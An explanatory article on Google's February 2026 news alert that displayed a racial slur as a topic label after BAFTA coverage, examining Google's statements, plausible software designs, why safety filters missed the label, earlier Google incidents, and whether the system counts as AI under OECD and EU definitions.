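# Google's apology for a BAFTA news alert containing a racial slur (February 2026)

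## The awards ceremony, the alert and Google's statements

On Monday 23 February 2026, the Google app sent some users a news alert about the British Academy Film Awards (BAFTAs). Below the headline of a linked article, the alert read "See more on" followed by the N-word, spelled out in full. The Hollywood news site Deadline and others called the alert AI-generated. Google apologised on Tuesday 24 February, blaming safety filters that had not worked and denying that the error involved AI. A public monitor of AI incidents still recorded the event. Google appears to have published no technical report, so almost everything known about the cause comes from a few sentences its spokespeople gave to journalists.

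### The ceremony and the broadcast

The evening before the alert, John Davidson attended the BAFTA ceremony at the Royal Festival Hall in London. Davidson is a Scottish campaigner who has Tourette syndrome, and the film *I Swear* is about his life. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the film had six nominations and won two awards, one of them for Robert Aramayo, who plays Davidson. Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, two Black actors who star in the film *Sinners*, were on stage presenting the prize for visual effects when Davidson involuntarily shouted the N-word. They paused briefly and carried on.

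NDTV's *Google "Deeply Sorry" After Notification For BAFTA Uses N-Word* (2026) reports that the organisers had told the audience beforehand that Davidson might have verbal tics. He later left the auditorium and watched the rest of the ceremony from another room. From the stage, the host, Alan Cumming, mentioned "some strong language in the background" and thanked the audience for its understanding. Hannah Beachler, the production designer of *Sinners*, wrote on X that it had happened three times that night, once directed at her on the way to dinner, and that a "throw away apology" had made things worse. TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for ‘Sinners’ News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026) quotes both Cumming and Beachler.

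Tics of this kind, in which a person involuntarily says obscene or offensive things, are called coprolalia. Zito (2026) writes in *The BAFTA Tourette racial slur controversy, explained* that it affects about 10% to 20% of people with Tourette syndrome. Zito, a sociologist who has the syndrome, adds that a cue in the surroundings can trigger a tic that fits the scene, so the fit doesn't show what the person thinks. Davidson said he was "deeply mortified" if anyone took his tics "to be intentional or to carry any meaning", according to The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*.

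The television broadcast turned a painful moment in the hall into a national scandal. The BBC began showing the ceremony two hours after it started, as is usual for these awards, and left the slur in. Producers working in a truck said that they had not heard it, according to The Irish Times' *Bafta N-word controversy* (2026). The BBC told its staff that editors had cut a second racial slur from the same programme, according to TheWrap's *BAFTAs Broadcast Cut 2nd Racial Slur Before Including the Other ‘In Error’*. Executives at Warner Bros., the studio behind *Sinners*, had reportedly asked the BBC to remove the slur in time to keep it off the air. The recording stayed on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, until Monday. The BBC apologised, and its complaints unit later found that the slur "had no editorial justification", as reported in The Anglo-Celt's *BBC found to have breached editorial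 standards over Bafta racial slur*. A review published by BAFTA found weaknesses in the academy's own planning.

By Monday, many web pages were discussing the slur, but news outlets generally wrote "the N-word" instead of printing it. Google's explanation of its mistake depends on that practice.

### The alert, part by part

A push notification, or alert, is a short message that an app sends to a phone, such as a storm warning from a weather app. It often appears on the lock screen. Unlike a search result, an alert arrives without the user searching for or opening anything, so someone with no interest in the BAFTAs could pick up a phone on Monday and find the slur on it.

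Mediaite's *Google Apologizes for Sending Out AI-Generated Push Notification That Used the N-Word* dates the alert to Monday morning but gives no hour or time zone. The alert linked to an article in The Hollywood Reporter, an American film industry trade magazine, and showed the article's headline, "How the Tourette's Fallout Unfolded at the BAFTA Film Awards". Below the headline was a line that read "See more on" followed by a topic label, which names what the linked article is about. In this alert, the topic label was the N-word.

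The Hollywood Reporter's headline contains neither the slur nor any substitute for it. Variety's report, *Google ‘Deeply Sorry’ for BAFTA News Alert That Included N-Word*, makes clear that Google added the offending line. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone at The Hollywood Reporter wrote the line or saw it before the alert went out.

Accounts of the wording differ a little. The Daily Beast gives the line once as "See more on" and once as "See more about", while nearly all other outlets have "on". Gadget Review's *Google Apologizes After Using The N-Word in News Alert* says the alert linked to a Deadline article, but every other report that names a publication names a different one. This is probably a mix-up, since Deadline's report on the alert was the one that other outlets copied.

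Reports also differ in how they present the slur. Most state only that the N-word followed, but the Daily Beast and Landymore's *Google Apologizes for Sending the Worst Push Notification You Can Possibly Imagine* print it in the plural, with some letters masked. Two ideas from linguistics help explain why that one letter might matter.

A euphemism is a milder expression used in place of an offensive or painful one, such as "passed away" for "died". "The N-word" is an unusual euphemism because it stands for one exact word, which most adult English speakers can supply at once. It spares readers the word itself rather than softening a fact, as "passed away" does.

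The other idea is the difference between using a word and mentioning it. People use a word when they apply it to someone or something, and mention it when they only talk about the word itself. "Boston is cold in February" uses the name of the city, and "'Boston' has six letters" mentions it. A journalist who reports that a man shouted a slur is mentioning the slur, not calling anyone by it. Many people find this word hurtful even when a speaker only mentions it, so newspapers write "the N-word" even in reports that no one could mistake for abuse.

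If the slur was singular, the topic label "See more on" followed by the slur could barely pass as a mention of the word, offering more articles about the word itself. If it was plural, that reading is hard to sustain, because the label offers more articles about a group of people and calls them by the slur, which is a degrading use of the word. There is no sign that any person chose the words, and no one at Google need have meant them that way. But readers had only the text on the screen to go by, and on the evidence of the two outlets that show the label's form, it read as an insult to Black people.

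The alert became public when Danny Price, an Instagram user, posted a screenshot criticizing it. *Google apologises for news alert about BAFTAs racial slur* (Winston, 2026) quotes the post: "What an interesting Black History month this has turned out to be". (Americans observe Black History Month in February.) Landymore, of the technology site Futurism, calls Price an influencer and credits the post with making the blunder go viral. Other screenshots circulated on X. Deadline chose not to embed Price's post because the slur was legible in it, according to a long excerpt from Deadline's report on the gossip site Celebitchy.

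### What Google told the press

Slightly different versions of Google's statement reached the press on Tuesday 24 February. A spokesperson told Deadline, "We're very sorry for this mistake", and the same words appear in TheWrap and in USA TODAY's *Google apologizes after racial slur was seen in BAFTAs news alert* (Ardrey, 2026). Variety's version was "We're deeply sorry for this mistake", as was the BBC's, according to NDTV, and Forbes's, according to Gadget Review. Both versions went on to say, in nearly the same words, that Google had "removed the offensive notification" and was working to prevent a repeat. Most reports don't name the spokesperson, but AIChief's *Google 'Deeply Sorry' for Racist Push Notification*, a summary of a report by The Verge, gives the name Brianna Duff.

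Google explained the error in a single sentence, which Deadline, Variety and USA TODAY all quote. It said its systems "recognized a euphemism for an offensive term on several web pages" and then "accidentally applied the offensive term to the notification text". Google did not name the euphemism, but it was almost certainly "the N-word", given what the pages were about.

Google also sent Deadline two blunter sentences, which Deadline added to its story as a clarification. The first was "This system error did not involve AI." The second was about the automatic checks meant to stop offensive text before users see it: "Our safety filters did not properly trigger, which is what caused this." Gadget Review reports that Google also told Forbes that AI was not involved. Variety and USA TODAY report both points, mostly in their own words.

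Taken together, Google's statements describe two failures. A system replaced a euphemism with the slur, and a filter then let the result through. Yet in its sentence about the filters, Google presents them as the cause. That is fair because they were the last chance to stop the mistake, but Google does not explain how the slur got into a draft alert, beyond the word "accidentally".

Google is quoted as saying that the *error* did not involve AI. The phrase "not AI-generated" is Deadline's, and it describes how the text was produced. The two statements may well mean the same thing, but Google did not say what kind of software recognised the euphemism, so its words do not establish how the rest of the system works.

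Google told Variety that the alert had gone to only a very small subset of the app's users who receive push notifications. USA TODAY quotes the fuller wording, "only a very small subset of Google app users who get push notifications". Google gave no figure, and TheWrap, citing Forbes, reports that the exact number is unknown. Because the Google app comes installed on a great many phones, a very small subset of its users could be a few hundred people or thousands.

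A Google spokesperson said the company had removed the notification from users' devices after catching it, TheWrap reports. An unread alert could therefore disappear, though the screenshots would remain. Google also said it was "working on improved guardrails for our push notification systems", according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage* (2026). It described those systems as "designed to accurately characterise content from across the web" and called the alert "a mistake that shouldn't have happened". None of these reports describes the guardrails or gives a date for them.

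### Where the reports disagree

Sources differ on which app sent the alert. NDTV, drawing on the BBC's report, mentions Google News, which it says is among the most downloaded news apps in the United States. Google's statement refers to "Google app users". Google News is a separate app that carries only news, while the Google app is mainly for search and also shows a feed of articles. Google's wording should settle this, because the company knows which app sent the alert and had no obvious reason to name the wrong one.

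It is unclear how quickly Google responded. Google told USA TODAY that it "caught the mistake quickly". Landymore writes that the apology came after the incident had "gained news coverage", which sounds like a reaction to bad press. Both can be true, because Google may have withdrawn the alert on Monday and said nothing in public until reporters called. The Free Press Journal writes that Google removed the alert once it "was flagged", but does not say whether an employee, a user or a journalist flagged it. No times have been published for the alert's sending or removal, so Google's statement is the only evidence that it acted quickly. The public apology came a day after the alert, when Price's screenshot was already in the news.

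The last difference concerns the cause of the error. According to NDTV's paraphrase of what Google told the BBC, the company's tools detected the slur itself in multiple online reports and then used it to describe the story. That would be a simpler error, copying a word that was already on the page. Gadget Review writes that the filters failed to trigger on a euphemism, but by Google's account the euphemism was on the web pages and the text that should have triggered the filters was the slur. The sentence that three outlets quote in nearly identical form contradicts both versions, and a quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase. If the quotation is accurate, the pages that Google's systems drew on used a euphemism, and Google's software replaced it with the slur.

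## How a euphemism could become a spelled-out slur and pass the filter

In its one-sentence explanation, Google did not say how the euphemism on the web pages became the slur in the alert. Any account of that step is inferred from Google's wording, its public documentation and the usual ways of building such software.

In the BBC's version, reported by Hays in *Google apologises for Baftas alert to 'see more' on racial slur*, the system found the slur itself online. Ordinary keyword software could have turned it into a label by counting the words on pages about one event and picking a word far more common there than elsewhere.

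The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. If a spokesperson told the BBC that the system had recognised "the N-word" on many pages, a reporter could easily have taken that to mean the slur itself, because people also use the euphemism to refer to the slur. Some pages may also have spelled out the slur. News outlets masked it, but people arguing about the ceremony on forums and social media may not have. Still, any design that fits Google's quoted sentence has to turn the euphemism into the slur.

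### Where Google's topics come from

The "See more on" line in the BAFTA alert did much the same job on a lock screen as the topic headers in Discover, Google's feed of articles that people see without searching. Google's *Discover new information and inspiration with Search, no query required* introduced the feed's new name and a header on each card that named its topic, explained why the user was seeing it and led to more on the same topic.

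Discover draws on the Knowledge Graph, a database that Google launched in 2012. Google has put its size at over 500 billion facts about five billion entities (people, places and things). The facts come from the web and from open and licensed databases, and Wikipedia is a common source. *Helping you along your Search journeys* (Fox, 2018) describes an addition to the graph called the Topic Layer. Google's software analyses web content on a topic, develops "hundreds and thousands of subtopics" from it, and looks for patterns in how they relate.

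Google also uses topics to choose alerts. According to its help page for the app, notifications cover things like TV shows, sports teams and "trending search topics", and users' past searches can affect which ones they receive. 9to5Google, a news site about Google's products, quoted the company as saying that an earlier kind of alert was available only for "some trending topics, like people, places, or things".

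Google had a huge stock of topics that software had built, and it routinely attached them to articles and alerts. But none of this proves that the label in the BAFTA alert came from the Knowledge Graph.

### Three candidate designs

Suppose that "vopper" is a slur for people from a certain island, and that newspapers print "the V-word" instead. A guest at a harbour festival shouts the slur during the mayor's speech. A newspaper runs an article headlined "Mayor Cuts Short Festival Speech" and mentions in the third paragraph that a guest shouted the V-word. Several other papers report the same thing. Google's software now has to produce an alert with the headline and a "See more on" line.

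One way a euphemism could become a spelled-out slur is through entity linking, which matches an expression in a text to an entry in a database of known things, each with a preferred name. Search engines need this because the same thing can have several names, and names can be ambiguous. "Paris", for example, may mean the French capital or Paris Hilton.

In the example, the software picks out "mayor", "harbour festival" and "the V-word" as possible references to entries in the store. It finds two candidates for "the V-word", the insult and a documentary film called *The V-Word*. The surrounding text is about shouting and offence, so the software chooses the insult and attaches that entry's number, say 4071, to the article. Several pages about the festival have the same number, so entry 4071 gets a high score for importance and becomes the topic. Finally, the software prints the entry's preferred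 name, and the alert reads "See more on vopper". The euphemism was lost when the software replaced it with a number, because the number is the same whether an article prints the insult, masks it or describes it.

Google Cloud's *Entity*, a reference page for a text-analysis tool that Google sells to developers, describes records of this kind. Each record gives an entity a "representative name" and lists the wording found in the text separately, under "mentions". It also includes a salience score from 0 to 1 for how central the entity is to the text and, where available, a Knowledge Graph identifier. A program that built labels from the representative name would print the same label whatever words the journalist had chosen. The tool is only an illustration, as there is no evidence that the alert system used it. It also currently supports only mentions that are proper nouns, which "the N-word"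 arguably is not.

A simpler design is a table that expands masked words. One column holds "the V-word", "v-word" and "v****r", and the other holds "vopper" beside each of them. Such a table helps a search for the insult find articles that mask it, and helps moderators catch abusers who disguise it with asterisks. In the example, the software first runs every article through the table, so its working copy of the newspaper's third paragraph has a guest shouting "vopper". A keyword program then looks for a word that is frequent in the festival articles and rare elsewhere. "Vopper" scores highest by a wide margin, and the alert reads "See more on vopper". The mistake is to take text for the public from a working copy that nobody was supposed to see.

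The third possible explanation is that the label came from popular searches. Google Trends, a public tool that shows what people search for, already links related searches. Google's *Find related searches* explains that "top" searches are those people make most often in the same session as a given term, while "rising" searches are those whose volume has grown most. Google Trends tags searches that grow by more than 5,000% as "Breakout". After the festival, many readers would see "the V-word" in an article and search for the word it stood for. Some would type "vopper meaning" and others just "voppers". Software that had linked the festival articles to "the V-word", and "the V-word" to those searches, might use the fastest-growing short search as its label. The alert would then read "See more on voppers".

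A slur could remain in a list like that. Google removes terms from Trends that may be explicitly sexual, but it says it does not filter controversial topics and warns that some inappropriate material may still appear. It is unknown whether the alert system used Trends data.

Google's sentence fits the searches design worst, because it mentions web pages but not what people searched for. It fits both entity linking and the expansion table well. Entity linking also matches the systems Google has documented and explains why the slur appeared in a line reserved for topics.

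Under all three designs, the software must also have ranked the slur above Tourette's and the BAFTA Film Awards, which were both named in The Hollywood Reporter's headline and would have made harmless labels. This could have happened if the software chose the topic by comparing many pages about the scandal, which would explain why Google mentioned "several web pages" when the alert linked to only one.

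### What the plural suggests

The form of the slur, including its ending, is one of the few pieces of evidence that could distinguish between the designs. Cassius' *Google Apologizes For Using N-Word In News Alert For BAFTA Controversy* prints it in the plural with one letter masked, as two other outlets do. Courquet-Lesaulnier, in *If It Wasn't AI, Who Put the N-Word in Google's Push Alert?*, describes the word as "Completely spelled out. Hard 'er' and all." The alert therefore used the standard spelling of the slur, not the variant ending in "a", which is common in song titles and in casual speech among some Black Americans.

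If the system used simple entity linking, the label should have been singular. Encyclopedias normally title an article about a word with the word itself, in the singular, and a store built partly from encyclopedias would contain those titles. An expansion table should also give the singular, because "the N-word" is singular. It would give the plural only if the pages contained a masked plural, such as one written with asterisks and a final "s".

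A label taken from searches could easily be plural. According to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, results for a singular search term exclude the plural, while a topic groups terms that share a concept. A list of raw search terms would therefore count "vopper" and "voppers" separately, and either could rank first.

So the plural supports the searches design, but Google's own words count against it. A topic could also have a plural name if software both built and named it. On its Knowledge Graph help page, Google offers to remove names when there is strong evidence that its automated systems "have not made the most representative selection", so software chooses at least some of the names that people see. A program that named a topic after the most common wording for it, on web pages or in searches, could choose a plural. A final step might also make nouns plural because "See more on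 electric cars" reads better than "See more on electric car". Fox's own examples of things to explore were "Pugs" and "Yorkshire Terriers".

The best guess is probably that entity linking connected the euphemism to an automatically named topic, but a brief explanation from a Google engineer could prove this wrong.

### How safety filters work

The oldest kind of safety filter compares a text with a list of banned words and blocks it if there is a match. Such filters are fast and predictable, but they ignore context. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers can avoid this by matching only whole words, but then any plural or variant spelling missing from the list will get through.

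The other main kind of filter is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from examples people labelled as acceptable or not. It scores each text, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Google has published one such classifier, ShieldGemma, which takes a text and a written policy and returns the probability that the text breaks the policy. Chance and Chang (2026) note in *Policy Over Purpose* that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly names racial slurs. Nothing suggests that Google used ShieldGemma for its alerts, but the company clearly knew how to build a classifier for this purpose.

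Setting the classifier's threshold means balancing misses, which let offensive text through, against false alarms, which block harmless text. Suppose a company drafts 100,000 alerts a month, 50 of them offensive, and tries its classifier at three thresholds. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Offensive alerts stopped | Offensive alerts missed | Harmless alerts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
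| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 46 | 4 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 1 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents nine more offensive alerts and blocks 1,900 more harmless ones, or about 211 for each offensive alert prevented. Many of the harmless alerts would be news about racism, which contains the words that raise the score. A news service that blocked them all would keep its readers from learning about racist abuse.

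That trade-off applies to articles and headlines, but hardly to a topic label. If a filter wrongly removes a label, the alert can still go out with its headline, and the user loses only one link. Google also had no good reason to invite people who hadn't asked for anything to "see more on" a slur. It could have applied the strictest possible word list to that line with almost no downside.

### What studies of classifiers have found

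Most research in this area concerns false alarms, particularly whether a classifier can distinguish using offensive words from only mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with expert rebuttals that often repeated some of their words. They did the same for misinformation, using replies from social media users and recruited participants. They then asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it.

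GPT-4, the best of the three, misclassified 20% of the mentions in the hate-speech set as uses, and about 4% of the uses as mentions. When asked only to detect hate speech, it flagged 8.9% of the experts' replies as hateful. Perspective, a moderation tool that many platforms relied on, flagged 20% of them on its toxicity score and missed 37% of the hateful statements. Errors on the two tasks were correlated. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had misclassified as uses, compared with 4.5% of the others.

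Better instructions made GPT-4 much less likely to flag replies to hate speech. When Gligorić and colleagues gave it a definition of the distinction and worked examples, and told it to reason step by step, it flagged only 1.6% of these replies. The share of hateful statements it caught fell slightly, from 80% to 78%.

Commercial tools make similar mistakes on a large scale. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that they often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services too often blocked slurs reclaimed by the groups they insult, as well as replies to hate speech.

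Reclaimed slurs are a related problem, since a speaker who has reclaimed a slur still uses it, but without contempt. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Scores across all three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the N-word, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the highest score was 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The models were small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not reflect how the best current ones perform.

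In these studies, filters were generally more likely to block a text if it contained a slur, even when they should not have blocked it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) showed this most directly in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. They sent more than 107,000 comments through the automatic moderation of Twitch, a live video site. Up to 94% of the hateful messages got through on some datasets. When they added slurs to those messages, Twitch's filter removed all of them.

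A spelled-out slur is therefore about the easiest thing for a filter to catch. A working filter of either kind would very probably have blocked the finished line of the BAFTA alert, so the more likely explanation is that no filter received the line in its final form.

An experiment with hidden slurs suggests the same thing. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. One sentence in each pair applied a slur to a woman and the other condemned doing so. They replaced every slur with the same neutral marker, so that a classifier had only the surrounding words to go on. The best of five simple classifiers flagged none of the condemnations as abuse, but it passed 14 of the 72 insults as harmless. A leading language model got every sentence right, though the sentences came from templates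 and are tidier than real speech.

### How the check could have missed the label

Engineers can place a filter at several points between an article and an alert. One option is to filter the source articles, but rejecting every article that discusses a slur would block alerts about racism, and a word list would not flag an article that wrote "the N-word".

A filter can also check the topic vocabulary, the stock of possible labels. Google lists hateful content and vulgar language among the things its systems are supposed to keep out of Knowledge Graph displays, and concedes that at the scale of its search engine "no system can be perfect". The vocabulary should still contain an entry for the slur, because someone who searches for the history of the word should find it. The same entry is unfit for an unrequested alert, so the filter has to block its use as a label without removing the entry.

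The last place is the finished text, after all substitutions. Only there does the filter check exactly what the user will read.

The simplest explanation is that the filter checked the alert too early. In the invented example, the draft reads "See more on the V-word" when the filter checks it, and the filter correctly lets it pass. The software then swaps in the preferred name and sends the alert without checking it again. With entity linking, the draft might contain no words when the filter checks it, only the number 4071, which no word list would catch.

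The filter may also have checked only headlines. An engineer might reasonably filter those because they come from outside publishers, and trust labels because they come from Google's own vocabulary. Or the word list may have contained only the singular and required an exact match, though it is hard to believe that anyone compiling such a list would forget the plural of this word. A classifier that received the whole alert might have classified it as news about a slur because of the headline, and so treated the slur in the label as a mention rather than a use. Some systems also send a message anyway if a filter crashes or takes too long, because their designers would rather risk an unchecked message than a late one.

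Google's phrase "did not properly trigger" is compatible with all of these. But it implies that filters existed and should have triggered, so it fits less well with a system in which nobody had planned to check labels.

The order of events is another reason to prefer Google's quoted sentence to the BBC's paraphrase. If the slur had come from the web pages, it would have been in the text throughout, and a filter at any stage could have caught it. But if the pages contained only the euphemism, the text would have passed every check before the substitution, and only a later check could have caught the slur.

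### Which failure caused the alert

Google told Deadline that the failure of its filters "is what caused this". A working filter would have stopped the alert, but the software's substitution of the slur for the journalists' euphemism was also a cause, in the sense common in law and everyday reasoning that the result would not have happened without it. If the software had kept the journalists' wording, the line would have read "See more on the N-word", which is clumsy and perhaps tasteless but would not have put the slur on anyone's phone.

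Google would be right to single out the filters if its software routinely stores the slur as the name of an entry because people look the word up. The substitution would then have been by design, and the filter would be the part that failed. But Google also described the slur as "accidentally applied" to the text, which makes this explanation hard to accept.

Suppose the substitution puts a slur into 200 draft alerts a year and the filter misses one in a hundred of them. Two offensive alerts a year would go out. Halving either the number of drafts containing slurs or the filter's miss rate would halve that total, but a company that improved only its filter would still produce 200 drafts a year that it had to catch. If the filter runs before the substitution, it would miss all 200.

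If that last possibility were right, and the system always expanded "the N-word" and never checked the result, it should have sent many such alerts before February 2026, because newspapers have used the euphemism for decades. Courquet-Lesaulnier, who lists earlier racist failures by Google, mentions no such alerts. Perhaps the euphemism had rarely been the main topic of so many articles at once, as it was on the Monday after the BAFTAs. Or Google may have changed something in the system shortly before, though it didn't mention a change in its statements.

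### Two earlier cases

Google had a similar problem in May 2015, when people discovered that searching Google Maps for the N-word followed by "house" brought up the White House, then the home of Barack Obama. Search Engine Land's *Google To Implement Googlebomb Fix To Prevent Racist Listings In Google Maps* reported the same kind of problem with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, and found that slurs against other groups also brought up places, including small record shops.

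Google explained that case better than it explained the alert. In *Sorry for our Google Maps search mess up*, a post on the company's Maps blog, Fitzpatrick (2015) wrote that Maps used content from across the web to match places with searches, and that the offensive results typically appeared "because people had used the offensive term in online discussions of the place". Search Engine Land explained the mechanism with the example of a sports shop. If a customer blogs that the shop is a great place for ski equipment, Google can show it to people searching for skis, even if the owner never listed them. The same software linked the White House to what racists were writing about President Obama.

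Both systems picked up an association from the web and misapplied it. In Maps, however, the slur was already on the web pages, and a user had to type it to get the result. The alert system supplied the slur itself, if Google's quoted sentence is accurate, and sent it to people who had not typed anything.

Fitzpatrick wrote that Google's 2015 repair would build on an earlier change to Google Search. Search Engine Land identified this as the 2007 fix for "Googlebombing", a prank in which people made a page rank for embarrassing words by using them in links to it. Pranksters had made George W. Bush's official page the top result for "miserable failure". After the fix, a page was much less likely to rank for words in a link if they didn't also appear on the page. A similar rule for alerts would drop any label whose words are missing from the linked article. If The Hollywood Reporter's article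 masked the slur, as news outlets generally did, that rule would have stopped the alert without any judgement about what is offensive. It would also have blocked plenty of useful labels, such as "Film awards" on an article that names only the BAFTAs, so Google would probably have had to reserve it for sensitive words.

In the other case, a TikTok user named Shay posted a video in which she asked a Google Home Mini, a small voice-controlled speaker, to play Jay-Z songs that have a form of the N-word in their titles. The speaker read the word aloud in full. *Incident 383* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, dates the case to 4 October 2022. Gizmodo's *Google Had to Stop Google Homes From Saying the N-Word* reports that in other titles the speaker had beeped out one swear word and read another out with its asterisk.

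Shay said that a few years earlier her speaker had read out the N-word with asterisks too, so the title's text must have been masked at that time. One plausible explanation for the later loss of the mask is that Google began to take titles from a source that printed them in full, and that the beep, which worked on the sound, did not yet cover the N-word. That would be close to the BAFTA failure, with an official name replacing a masked one and a later check failing to catch it. This is a guess, because Google gave no explanation. A spokesperson apologised for "the pain caused by Assistant's use of this word" and announced an immediate update, but did not answer Gizmodo's questions about what determined which words the speaker censored. While still on the phone with Gizmodo, Shay asked for the song again, and the speaker beeped.

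## Whether the system counts as AI

Google told Deadline that the error "did not involve AI" in response to people on social media who had blamed generative AI, meaning a model that composes new text, images or sound, as Hays reports. That denial could mean only that AI did not write a few words of the alert, or it could mean that none of the software behind the alert used AI. Google's statements support some versions of the claim much better than others.

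### Three meanings of "not AI"

The narrowest version is that no generative model wrote the text. That could be true even of a system that relied heavily on machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, doesn't write text, but it has learned from past transactions what fraud tends to look like.

In its broadest form, the claim that the system was not AI would mean that no part of it used machine learning, including the software that read the web pages, whatever ranked the topics, and the safety filter.

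A third version is that the error arose in a part that was not AI, even if other parts were. In the same way, a puncture in a car with AI lane-keeping is a breakdown that does not involve AI.

Google's words clearly support the claim about generative AI. Taken literally, the denial that The Daily Beast quotes goes further and rules out any AI as the cause of the error, but it does not cover the whole system. Google's account of software that "recognised a euphemism" is, if anything, a reason to suspect that the system included learned models, because engineers commonly use them to work out what an expression refers to. A spokesperson could easily have said that the alert system does not use AI, but people write press statements in a hurry, so the omission is only weak evidence that it does.

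### The OECD and EU definitions

Many governments have drawn on the definition of an AI system used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD adds that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after release. The definition is not law, but the OECD uses it to decide what to record as an AI incident.

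Article 3(1) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has nearly the same wording but moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the definition itself, so that an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after release can still qualify. The autonomy condition is easy to meet because it requires only some independence from human involvement.

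The word "infers" causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidance on it on 6 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). The later text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), calls the capacity to infer an indispensable condition. The Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to how a system is built, and it accepts two families of technique. One is machine learning, as in a spam filter trained on emails that people have marked as spam or not. In the other, software draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have written down, as early programs for medical diagnosis did, so a system can count as AI without having learned anything from data.

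Outside the definition are systems that only follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a phrase from the Act's preamble. The Commission describes four kinds of software that it would exclude:

- programs that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month;
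- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula;
- simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The boundary is unclear. A program for medical diagnosis also follows rules that people wrote, and the Commission says such programs reason through operations that include searching and matching, which database queries also perform. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

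The EU amended the Act after the alert but did not change this definition. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrites the Act's definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions about company size. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Four hypothetical systems

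Consider again the invented slur "vopper" and its euphemism "the V-word". Imagine four systems that each turn newspaper articles about the harbour festival into the line "See more on vopper". All four run on computers, have the objective of labelling an article, and put text on people's phones without anyone approving it. They therefore meet every condition in both definitions except possibly inference, so whether each one counts as AI depends on whether it infers.

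**A fixed lookup table** that expands masked words, with every row typed in by employees, is almost certainly not AI under the AI Act, because people wrote every rule. Adding a program that picks the topic by counting words would probably not change that, since the Commission also excludes systems that a basic statistical rule could match in performance. The OECD's monitor page lists no exclusions, but there is a good reason not to count the table as AI there either. If looking up a word counted as inferring an output from an input, a pocket dictionary app would also be an AI system.

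**A learned entity linker.** The software was trained on thousands of articles in which people marked what each expression refers to, and it estimates that "the V-word" in the festival story refers to the entry for the insult. It learned from data how to produce its output, so it is an AI system under both definitions. Google could object that this kind of linking is old technology, but spam filters, the Commission's own example of AI, are old too. The Commission's statement that many years of established use can suggest that a system does only basic data processing is about optimisation methods.

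**A language model** like those behind chatbots takes the articles as input and generates "See more on vopper". This system is AI under both definitions, and it is the only one of the four that is generative in the ordinary sense.

**If a learned tagger feeds a fixed template**, the system as a whole would very probably count as AI. The tagger is a trained classifier that assigns each article one number from a list of topics. Ordinary code then looks up the matching name and prints it after "See more on". Only the tagger is AI, but it decides what the line is about, and the Commission would look at the architecture and functions of the whole system. An engineer asked about the template alone could still truthfully say that it contains no AI.

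| System | AI under the OECD definition? | AI under the EU AI Act? | Generative AI? | Could the slur be an error outside the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lookup table | Probably not | No | No | Yes, there is no AI |
| Learned entity linker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the fault was in printing the entry's name |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since the model chose the word |
| Learned tagger and fixed template | Yes, as a whole | Yes, as a whole | No | Yes, if the fault was in the list of names or the template |

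The two definitions differ little, but both are broader than the everyday meaning of "AI", which since the arrival of chatbots has often been generative AI. The entity linker and the tagger fit both definitions but not this everyday meaning. If the system used either one, Google could correctly deny that AI wrote the alert, even though a lawyer could correctly call the system AI.

The same test applies to the safety filter, because Google said the filter's failure caused the error. Under the Act, a trained classifier counts as AI for the same reason a spam filter does, but a list of banned words does not. If a classifier checked the finished line and failed to block it, the error involved AI in the legal sense, and Google's denial is true only of generative AI. More likely, no filter received the line in its final form, in which case the fault was in the order of the steps rather than in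 the classifier.

### The argument that the system inferred a label

Someone who wants to show that the BAFTA alert came from an AI system can argue directly from the definitions:

1. A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs is an AI system.
2. Google's software took web pages as its input and produced a topic label as its output.
3. The pages contained only a euphemism and no person chose the label, so the software must have inferred it.
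4. Therefore, the software was an AI system.

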